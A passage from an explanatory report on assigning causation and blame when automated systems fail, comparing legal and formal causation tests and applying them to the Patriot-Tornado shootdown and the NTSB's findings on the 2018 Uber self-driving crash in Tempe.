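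By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). A United Nations mission has since put the death toll at 157 and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

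## Testing whether each fault was a cause

After listing the faults, investigators have to work out which ones contributed to the harm. Lawyers and philosophers have developed several tests for this, which usually give the same result in a simple accident. The tests give different results when two safeguards fail at once and either failure alone would have been enough to cause the harm. This can easily happen when different organizations run the safeguards.

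### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a fault is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Supreme Court of the United States held in *Burrage v. United States* (2014) that this is the ordinary legal meaning of one thing resulting from another. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge on several drugs. Burrage faced at least 20 years in prison if the death resulted from the heroin. Two medical experts thought the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. One said only that death would have been "very less likely." The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, the jury convicted, and the Supreme Court reversed.

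The Court explained the test with baseball. If the first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, even though it also took good pitching. If the team wins 5–2, the win did not result from that home run. An event can have many but-for causes, so an organization cannot clear itself by pointing out that someone else's fault was also a cause. A defence lawyer in California once argued that there could be no claim over a child's drowning if the child's inability to swim was a but-for cause. The inability to swim was a but-for cause, but so was the defendants' negligence.

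The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when two or more faults were each enough to produce the result. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, discusses a Wisconsin case from 1927 in which two large fires merged and burned down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the test neither was a cause. Wright concludes that the test is reliable for identifying causes but not for ruling them out.

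Defenders of the but-for test sometimes answer by describing the harm more exactly. Suppose a man is shot just as a poison he drank takes effect. He would have died anyway, but he would not have died bleeding, so the gunshot was a but-for cause of that particular death. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reject this answer because it counts far too many things as causes. A passing pedestrian exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the bullet, and so would also be a cause of the death, described that exactly.

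British judges faced this problem in nationwide insurance disputes over COVID-19 closures. Some businesses were insured against outbreaks of disease near their premises, and insurers argued that cases elsewhere would have shut those businesses anyway. The UK Supreme Court rejected this but-for argument and took a more flexible approach, as Pointon, Thompson and Soar (2021) explain in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*. According to *The law of causation*, a legal commentary, the judges borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen could have done it. No single person was necessary, so under the but-for test none of the twenty caused the bus to fall.

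### Substantial factors

American courts have often dealt with such cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The second *Restatement of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of injury law by the American Law Institute, used the phrase in its definition of legal cause. It kept the but-for test as the general rule but made an exception for cases like the two fires, where two "actively operating" forces would each have been sufficient to cause the harm.

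Wright uses the example of a rusty chain to show where it fails. The chain can safely hold 200 pounds, but Bob neglects it until one link can hold only 150. Carol, who knows the limit but not about the rust, hangs 220 pounds on it, and the chain snaps at the rusty link. It would have snapped without the rust, because 220 pounds is over the limit, and it would have snapped if Carol had kept to 200 pounds, because of the rust. Neither fault therefore passes the but-for test. The exception does not help, because it requires both forces to be active and rust is a passive condition, so both Bob and Carol escape liability. Many latent conditions in automated systems are also passive. For example, a menu that hides a confidence figure does nothing until someone needs the figure.

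The word "substantial" also gives a jury little guidance. In the drowning case, California's Supreme Court approved an instruction that defined a legal cause as a cause that is a substantial factor in bringing about the injury, which is nearly circular. Jurors deciding what is substantial may also weigh how badly each party behaved, a question separate from causation. The American Law Institute eventually accepted this criticism, and its third *Restatement* treats "factual causation" and "scope of liability" separately. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) welcome the change, though they think some confusion remains in the details.

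Both the but-for test and the exception fail in an older New York case. Twenty-six mill owners each let a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. No single discharge was enough to cause the injury, and probably none was necessary. The court held that the owners had caused it together, although no one of them had caused it alone.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

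Wright's own test, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set", can explain that ruling. He first set it out in 1985, developing an idea of the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the test, a condition contributed to a harm if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without it.

To test whether a fault was a cause, an investigator picks out a group of conditions, including the fault, that really existed and together were enough to produce the harm. The investigator then takes the fault out of the group. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the fault was a cause, even if something outside the group might have produced the harm anyway.

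With the two fires, one group contains the first fire, the oxygen, the fuel along its path and a house still standing when the fire arrives. The second fire is not in this group, so the first still counts as a cause despite it. With the mills, suppose that any 15 discharges would have spoiled the land. Each mill belongs to a group of 15, and the other 14 would not have been enough without it, so every mill contributed. The test also works if one fire arrives hours before the other. The later fire was not a cause, because its group would have to include a house still standing when it arrived, and the house had already burned down.

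Stapleton proposes an easier procedure, in which the investigator imagines removing other factors one at a time until those left are just enough to cause the harm, then checks whether the harm would still happen without the fault in question. In the bus example, removing seven people makes each of the remaining thirteen necessary. Wright objects that this procedure cannot always show which of two competing processes actually caused the harm.

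Fumerton and Kress think Wright's test has the same weakness. In their main example, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a ship from reaching port. A second bridge has also collapsed farther up the river. Most people would say that the second collapse had no effect, because the ship never got that far. But the second collapse passes the test. The second bridge was down, the ship was downstream of it and there was no other route. Together, these facts guarantee that the ship would not reach port, and without the collapse the other two would not guarantee it.

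Wright replies that a set must be *causally* sufficient, meaning that every step of the process it describes must actually have happened. The ship never reached the second bridge, so that process was never completed. Fumerton and Kress answer that this uses the idea of causation to define causation. They are probably right, and the circularity is a serious problem for a philosophical definition. It matters less to an accident investigator, who can often follow the process through recorded data without first defining causation.

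Failed safeguards cause more trouble in practice. A car rental company fails to repair bad brakes, and a driver hits a pedestrian without pressing the brake pedal. Either omission alone was enough for the collision to happen. Courts have generally held that only the driver's omission was a cause, and Wright agreed, but the legal scholar David Fischer pointed out that Wright's original reasoning could equally show that only the company's omission was a cause. Wright's later answer depends on the order in which a safeguard's steps occur. The condition of the brakes matters only after someone presses the pedal, so the driver's omission stopped the process before the company's could have any effect. By contrast, if two people each forget to turn off one of two switches, and both switches had to be off to prevent a fire, both omissions are causes because neither switch depends on the other.

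The NESS test also requires that some set of conditions guaranteed the harm. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb set off by the decay of a radioactive element. Nothing guaranteed that it would explode that day, so planting it was not part of any set of conditions sufficient for the explosion, though it plainly caused it. AI models that pick their words partly by chance usually don't raise this difficulty, because their random numbers come from an algorithm. A developer with good enough records could in principle reconstruct the conditions that produced a particular output.

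Despite these objections, Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly do once they hear of it, though he is its leading advocate. He does not expect jurors to apply it in full, so he suggests asking them the looser question of whether the fault played a part, however small, in how the injury actually came about.

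### Halpern and Pearl's structural definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more mathematical definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) changed it again. All three versions start with a model. The analyst represents each relevant fact as a variable and writes an equation for how it depends on the others, then changes one variable and recalculates the rest.

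The definition has three conditions. The suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the suspected cause must change the outcome in at least one allowed set of circumstances. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts, so dropping a match and sneezing do not jointly count as the cause of a fire.

The versions differ in which circumstances they allow. The 2001 and 2005 versions allow the analyst to alter other facts, within limits. The 2015 version only allows the analyst to hold other facts fixed as they actually were. *X* = *x* meets the 2015 condition if there are an alternative value *x′* and a set of other variables *W* such that the outcome disappears when *X* changes to *x′* and everything in *W* keeps its actual value.

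In Halpern's standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock does not in fact hit the bottle. If an analyst holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it would not be decisive whichever facts the analyst held fixed.

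In another example, closer to the problem of several organizations, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company was a cause depends on how much pollutant it took to kill the fish. The NESS column below applies Wright's method to Halpern's figures.

| Fatal amount | But-for | NESS | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
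|---|---|---|---|---|
| **120 kg** | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| **80 kg** | A only | Both | A, and also B if A could have dumped some amount in between | A only |
| **50 kg** | Neither | Both | Both | The two together, each as part of a cause |

The 80-kilogram case is the hardest. A's pollution alone was enough, but B's 60 kilograms plus 20 of A's would also have been enough, so Wright counts B as a contributor. Halpern thinks the law would typically want to count B too. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, B's status depends on what A *could* have dumped, which seems strange. The last row is less odd than it looks, because Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the 2015 version.

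Critics have found counterexamples to each version. In one, a man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it, while a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death. The 2005 revision fixed that but left other counterexamples. When a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but both early versions count them as causes if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes.

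The 2015 version avoids those results but still gives other counterintuitive ones. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there. The victim survives. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so under all three versions the antidote caused the survival. Most people would disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

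Halpern's remedy is to exclude circumstances that are less normal than what actually happened. He had introduced this idea in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) to repair what he called a "serious defect" in the definition. The remedy works, but deciding what is normal in an organization can easily turn into deciding what its staff should have done. The same paper showed that a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples, so the choice between them may matter less than how the analyst describes the accident. Halpern admits he knows no way to prove any definition right, and settles for showing that his is useful.

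### The missing codes at the Patriot battery

The RAF board listed the Tornado's silent IFF and the Patriot battery's missing Mode 1 codes among the contributory factors in the loss of the aircraft. The board did not apply any of these tests, so the verdicts that follow are this report's, based on the board's findings.

A Mode 4 reply needed only a working transponder in the aircraft, because the battery's own Mode 4 equipment was working. A Mode 1 reply needed a working transponder and also codes loaded at the battery:

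friendly reply = Mode 4 works, or (Mode 1 works and the codes are loaded)

The board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. A Mode 1 reply might have prevented it too, since according to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of an IFF response was a factor in how Patriot classified a target. The board made no finding on whether it would have. Mode 1 is unencrypted and easier for an enemy to imitate, so a crew might have trusted a Mode 1 reply less.

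| What had failed in the aircraft | With the codes loaded | With the transponder repaired | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All power to the transponder** | Still no reply, and the crew fires | Mode 4 reply, no engagement | The transponder fault only |
| **Mode 4 only, and a Mode 1 reply would have stopped the crew** | Mode 1 reply, no engagement | Mode 4 reply, no engagement | Both faults |
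| **Mode 4 only, but the crew would have fired despite a Mode 1 reply** | The crew fires | Mode 4 reply, no engagement | The transponder fault only |

Whether an American battery's missing codes helped to cause the deaths therefore depends partly on which circuits had failed inside a British aircraft. The board could not settle this. It suspected a power supply failure, and there was no firm evidence that the transponder had replied at all during the mission. Both points suggest that the whole transponder had failed, in which case the missing codes made no difference. But the ground crew had not tested Mode 1 before the flight, so there was no earlier result to compare.

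The board listed the missing codes anyway, because they "increased the probability of the accident". This is a weaker claim than the but-for test requires. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20 per cent chance that only Mode 4 had failed, and that a Mode 1 reply would certainly have stopped the crew. Loading the codes would then have reduced the chance of the shootdown from 100 to 80 per cent. That reduction would meet ICAO's definition of a contributing factor but not the stricter Australian one, and it would not satisfy an ordinary civil court. The evidence in *Burrage* was stronger, and the US Supreme Court still refused to treat it as proof of causation.

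The board and the Court could both be right, because they were deciding different things. A safety board has good reason to report anything that raised the risk, since a battery should load its codes before the next flight whichever circuit failed on the last one. A criminal court decides whether to send someone to prison for a particular death. It would be a mistake to read the board's list as eight findings of but-for causation.

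The case of total power loss is less simple under the other tests than the table suggests. Under a plain reading of NESS, the missing codes were a cause even then, because a dead Mode 4 and a battery without Mode 1 codes were together enough to rule out any friendly reply, and a dead Mode 4 alone was not. This has the same structure as the car with bad brakes, so we have to apply Wright's rule about the order of operation. If the battery needed the codes to send a Mode 1 challenge, the missing codes stopped the process before the transponder's Mode 1 circuit could matter, and they were a cause. If it needed them only to check a reply, the silent transponder stopped the process first, and the missing codes were not a cause. It is unclear from the Ministry of Defence's summary at which step the battery used them.

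Under Halpern's 2015 definition, whether the missing codes were part of a cause depends on how the analyst models the transponder. If the model treats it as one component that either has power or does not, the missing codes are not part of a cause. If Mode 1 and Mode 4 have separate variables, the missing codes and the dead Mode 1 circuit together become a cause, because repairing both would have produced a reply even if Mode 4 had stayed silent. Since the verdict can change when the facts of the accident do not, an inquiry that uses such a model should publish it with the verdict so that the other side's engineers can challenge its structure.

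### Measuring how much each fault contributed

All these tests sort faults into causes and non-causes. People who have to answer for an accident usually want to know how much each fault contributed, and there are formulas for that too.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a fault's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the fault alone would change the outcome. A fault that is not a cause scores zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each vote scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

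In the invented hospital case, suppose that missing the tumour required the model's error and either the hidden confidence figure or the doctor's exhaustion, and that all three were present. The model's error is decisive without any change to the facts, so it scores 1. The hidden figure becomes decisive only if one fact is changed and the doctor is rested, so it scores 1/2. The exhaustion also scores 1/2, because it becomes decisive only if the figure is shown. The scores add up to 2, so they cannot be read as percentage shares.

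The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, does produce shares. The analyst imagines the faults arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and credits the harm to whichever fault completes it. A fault's share is the proportion of orders in which it does so. Three faults can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Fault that completes the harm |
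|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

The model's error gets a 4/6 (2/3) share of the blame, and the other two faults get 1/6 each. The shares always add up to 1, so they look usable in court.

The shares depend heavily on how the analyst lists the faults. If a harm needed one fault by the model's developer and one by the company that built the viewing software, each company's share is 1/2. But someone who looks more closely might list the software company's fault as five separate items.

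| Viewing company's faults | Developer's Shapley share | Viewing company's total Shapley share | Degree of responsibility of each viewing fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listed as one** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Listed as five, all of them necessary** | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| **Listed as five, any one of them enough** | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/5 |

The same company can end up with five-sixths of the total or one-sixth, depending on how its five faults combine. If they were steps in one botched release, all needed for the harm, listing them separately raises the company's share. If they were five defects that each hid the confidence figure, the company's share falls with every defect it adds, because the developer's single error looks more decisive by comparison. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a similar weakness, since each of the five defects scores only 1/5 when a single one would have scored 1.

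This problem also arises with real lists. If all eight of the RAF board's factors had been necessary, which the board did not find, the five on the Patriot side would have had a combined Shapley share of 5/8. Combining those five into a single entry called "Patriot system and procedures" would have left four entries and reduced the share to 1/4. An analyst could stop anyone from gaining by splitting or merging entries by dividing the total among organizations first and then among each one's faults. But the analyst would then have to decide what counts as one organization, for example whether the Army and the designers of Patriot's software belong together.

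Even with an agreed list, neither measure shows who deserves blame, because both depend only on how the harm varies when items on the list change. The Tornado's descent towards its base was necessary for the shootdown, so it would score 1 for degree of responsibility, although the crew were following the published procedure. A developer that concealed a known defect would get the same score as one that tested its model carefully but missed the defect. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, and say that moral judgements need both. The percentages that juries assign in lawsuits differ from these measures because jurors can take the parties' conduct into account.

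Chockler and Halpern offer a separate measure, the degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew. It averages the person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have it, they all have the same degree of blame, 1/10.

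This is closer to the ordinary idea of blame, but the formula cannot settle what someone should have known. That is the hardest part, and it is usually what the two sides are arguing about. In another of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the side effect, the degree of blame is zero. If a court decides that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, the degree is high.

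The degree of responsibility is more useful to engineers than to anyone assigning blame. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure how well a system tolerates faults, because a component that scores 1 can cause the failure without any other change. The Tornado's transponder would score 1 on every row of the IFF table, including the two where the missing codes made no difference. An air force could act on that score by fitting a warning light or checking IFF after take-off, without first deciding who was to blame for the shootdown.

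## Ranking the causes: the Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB ranks causes without a formula. It formally states the probable cause of an accident and lists contributing factors separately. The Indonesian investigators of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, by contrast, left their contributing factors unranked. For the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB named the inattention of the woman in the driver's seat as the probable cause and did not mention the software that failed to recognize a pedestrian anywhere in the statement.

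### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself around an 11-mile test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system that used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. She died at the scene.

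The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence of events from the car's data and video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **About 6** | | Looks down towards her phone |
| **5.6** | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
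| **5.2** | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | |
| **4.2** | Vehicle, assumed to be stationary | |
| **3.9** | Vehicle, expected to continue along the next lane | |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| **2.6** | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | |
| **2.5** | Bicycle, expected to continue along the next lane | |
| **1.5** | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | |
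| **1.2** | Bicycle in the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second | |
| **About 1** | | Looks up |
| **0.2** | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| **0.02** | | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |
| **0.7 after impact** | | Brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded its record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane.

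Vasquez's account streamed a television show on her phone from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet operators used to report events to Uber, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

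### The design choices behind the crash

Uber's software could recognize pedestrians, but its designers had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians trying to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. The company therefore knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to handle it.

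The software also left most emergencies to the operator. When avoiding a crash would take braking harder than about 0.7 g, or braking that built up too suddenly, the software waited one second. Uber added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. If the software then calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

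Removing the pause would not have helped much by itself, because the software would still not have braked hard for a crash it could not prevent. Even without that rule, its limit on how quickly braking could build up left too little time to slow the car much. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking within the software's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between about 30 and 35 mph. Immediate full braking, which the car was physically capable of, might have stopped it or left it moving slowly.

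The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking that could detect pedestrians, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. The technical problems were real, but the companies could have solved them earlier.

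Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing the tablet, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which let the company run more cars. It made the change less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), while competitors such as General Motors' Cruise kept two people in each car.

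Investigators had estimates of what would have happened if one part of the arrangement had been different.

| Change | Estimated result | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator watches the road** | Crash likely avoided or less severe | NTSB, from sight lines and braking tests |
| **Volvo's automatic braking stays on** | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo |
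| **The car runs Uber's software of September 2018** | Braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and no collision | Uber |

Two of these estimates came from companies with a stake in the answer. Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the pedestrian function's speed range. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorized dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

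Uber's later software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer held back braking. The simulation tested these changes together, so it is evidence that the software as a whole made the difference, but it does not show which flaw did.

If the estimates are right, the operator's inattention, the software's failure and the disabled Volvo braking all pass the but-for test. Each would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, so ranking them requires another criterion.

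### Three tiers of cause

The Board's three members adopted the staff's findings, probable cause and recommendations without amendment on 19 November 2019, according to Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019). The table shows the statement of cause beside the six recommendations.

| Place in the statement | What the NTSB named | Recommendations to that party |
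|---|---|---|
| **Probable cause** | The operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip | None |
| **Contributing** | Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all due to its inadequate safety culture | One: finish introducing a safety management system |
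| **Further factor** | Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk | None |
| **Further factor** | Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently | Two: require companies to apply before testing, and have experts review the applications |
| **Not named** | The federal road-safety regulator | Two: make developers submit safety self-assessments, and evaluate them |
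| **Not named** | The association of motor vehicle administrators | One: tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review applications |

There is strong evidence that Uber managed safety badly. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

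The factors in the third tier were weaker or harder to establish. Herzberg's blood contained enough methamphetamine to indicate impairment, but the NTSB could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, 380 feet away, but the median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash. The NTSB did not include the median in its statement of cause.

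Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept an operator in their test cars. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the governor's committee to oversee self-driving cars met only twice and decided that many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without making anyone much safer. The NTSB found that the state still had no proper approval process 20 months after Herzberg's death.

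### Why the software is missing from the statement

The NTSB does not explain why the statement leaves out the software's failure to classify Herzberg, but its findings suggest a reason. The agency treated the driving system as a product in development that should be expected to make errors, and saw the danger as depending on the safeguards around it. The findings therefore describe the misclassification as a risk that Uber "did not adequately manage", and the statement covers it only indirectly, under inadequate risk assessment.

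There is a good practical argument for this. Uber put operators in its cars because it knew the software would sometimes fail. Naming one company's classification error as the cause might have suggested that a software update would solve the problem, when dozens of other developers were testing immature systems with different errors on public roads.

But the same reasoning applies to the operator. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so it regarded her failure as expected too. Yet in its report, it named her failure as the probable cause and treated the software's expected failure as a risk for the company to manage, without explaining the difference.

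The software's immaturity also explains only part of what went wrong. Mistaking a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle is an error that a developer might discover only through testing. But discarding an object's history, making no allowance for jaywalking and not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable were design choices that engineers could have reviewed before the car went onto a public road.

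Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, came close to treating the two failures equally when he opened the meeting on the crash. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the actions of both the driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture. The statement that the Board adopted that day named the operator's failure as the probable cause, left out the driving system's and listed the safety culture as contributing.

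One explanation is that "probable cause" means the cause nearest in time to the harm. Green, an expert witness on human performance, argues this in *Death By Uber 4*. He thinks the NTSB analysed the crash well but drew the wrong conclusion. He traces the usage to Jerome Lederer, an early American air-safety official, who equated the probable cause with the proximate one and called more remote causes contributing factors. The NTSB's announcement supports Green's explanation. According to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019), the agency called the operator's lapse the "immediate cause", and Sumwalt described the collision as the last link of a long chain.

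Green also notes that the NTSB applied this rule inconsistently. Herzberg's walk into the car's path and the software's failure were just as close to the collision. The software was still holding back the brakes 0.2 seconds before impact, after Vasquez had looked up.

The ranking makes more sense as a judgement about the last safeguard. Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, and she did not. This is a coherent way to choose a probable cause, but it will lead investigators to choose the operator in every test programme that relies on one, however badly the company has designed the job.

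### Was the lapse predictable?

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. The NTSB reviewed research that found it in air traffic control, aviation accidents, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer, so better software can make the operator a poorer safeguard unless the company keeps the operator alert. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee the day after the Board's meeting, Sumwalt (2019) said that drivers of partly automated cars "are poor at monitoring automation" and perform badly at tasks that require passive vigilance.

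Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In Green's view, nobody could have watched that road with full attention for so many laps. He argues that her behaviour was a normal response to a situation Uber had created, and that Uber had far more time, knowledge and money than she did to prevent the crash. He also suspects the NTSB of habitually blaming people, citing a review of 27 of its accident investigations, 26 of which found a human cause. That figure is weak evidence of bias, since it would also be high if people really did make a mistake in most accidents.

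The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the wider pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the operators' errors.

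The Tempe case fits this idea in some respects. Vasquez had no say in the software's design, the disabled Volvo braking or the removal of the second operator, and the system gave her no useful warning. But she did have control of the car, because touching the brake or turning the wheel would have disengaged the driving system at once. Her control was limited in a subtler way than if the brake hadn't worked, because she had no realistic way to stay fully alert for hours.

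She had also broken a clear rule. Uber banned operators from using phones and could dismiss them for it, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. Starting a television show is a deliberate act, unlike a lapse of attention, and the show was already playing before the car reached a public road that evening. This partly answers the objection, because research on wandering attention is not an excuse for everything a person does with a phone.

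Uber could have foreseen the operator's lapse. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the month before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number of violations was probably higher, because Uber checked the recordings infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Yet it was still sending operators out alone. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also went back to using two operators per car.

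Green goes further and claims that Vasquez's distraction made no difference, because most drivers would have hit Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. In the NTSB's evidence on visibility, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but the officer was looking for one, and the test did not reproduce the actual positions of the cars and pedestrian.

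The estimate of braking time, however, looks cautious. From 44 mph, the car needed about 70 feet to stop under full braking, a distance it would otherwise cover in just over a second. An operator who was watching the road could have reacted late and still avoided Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. Green's claim also weakens his own case against Uber. If most alert drivers of ordinary cars would have hit her too, then preventing complacency would probably not have saved her, and Uber's failure to prevent it could hardly be a major cause.

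Defenders of the NTSB can also point to its six recommendations, all of which went to organizations. These are weak evidence of how the Board divided responsibility, though, because a safety agency has little reason to address a recommendation to one operator whom Uber had already laid off. NACTO's *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*, a statement from an association of city transport officials, praised the agency for focusing on "systemic causes", and readers of the full report could reasonably get the same impression. But many people will read only the statement of cause, whose first sentence is about the operator and her phone.

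The operator's lapse was probably both a breach of duty and a predictable result of how Uber ran its tests, and neither rules out the other. The NTSB found roughly this, but sorting the causes into tiers makes it harder to see.

No Board member dissented, but Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg added a concurring statement, printed with the NTSB's report. He refused to call the crash an accident because everything about it was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Landsberg blamed automation complacency for the operator's glances at her phone, and applied the same term to the managers who removed the second operator because everything was going so well. This broader use of the term is helpful because a long run without failures can mislead the people who decide on safeguards as easily as the person watching the road.

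Landsberg also wrote that Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety, while acknowledging that some would see this as blaming the victim. He most harshly criticized the federal regulator, whose guidance was only advisory. The Board's statement of cause does not name the regulator.

### One prosecution

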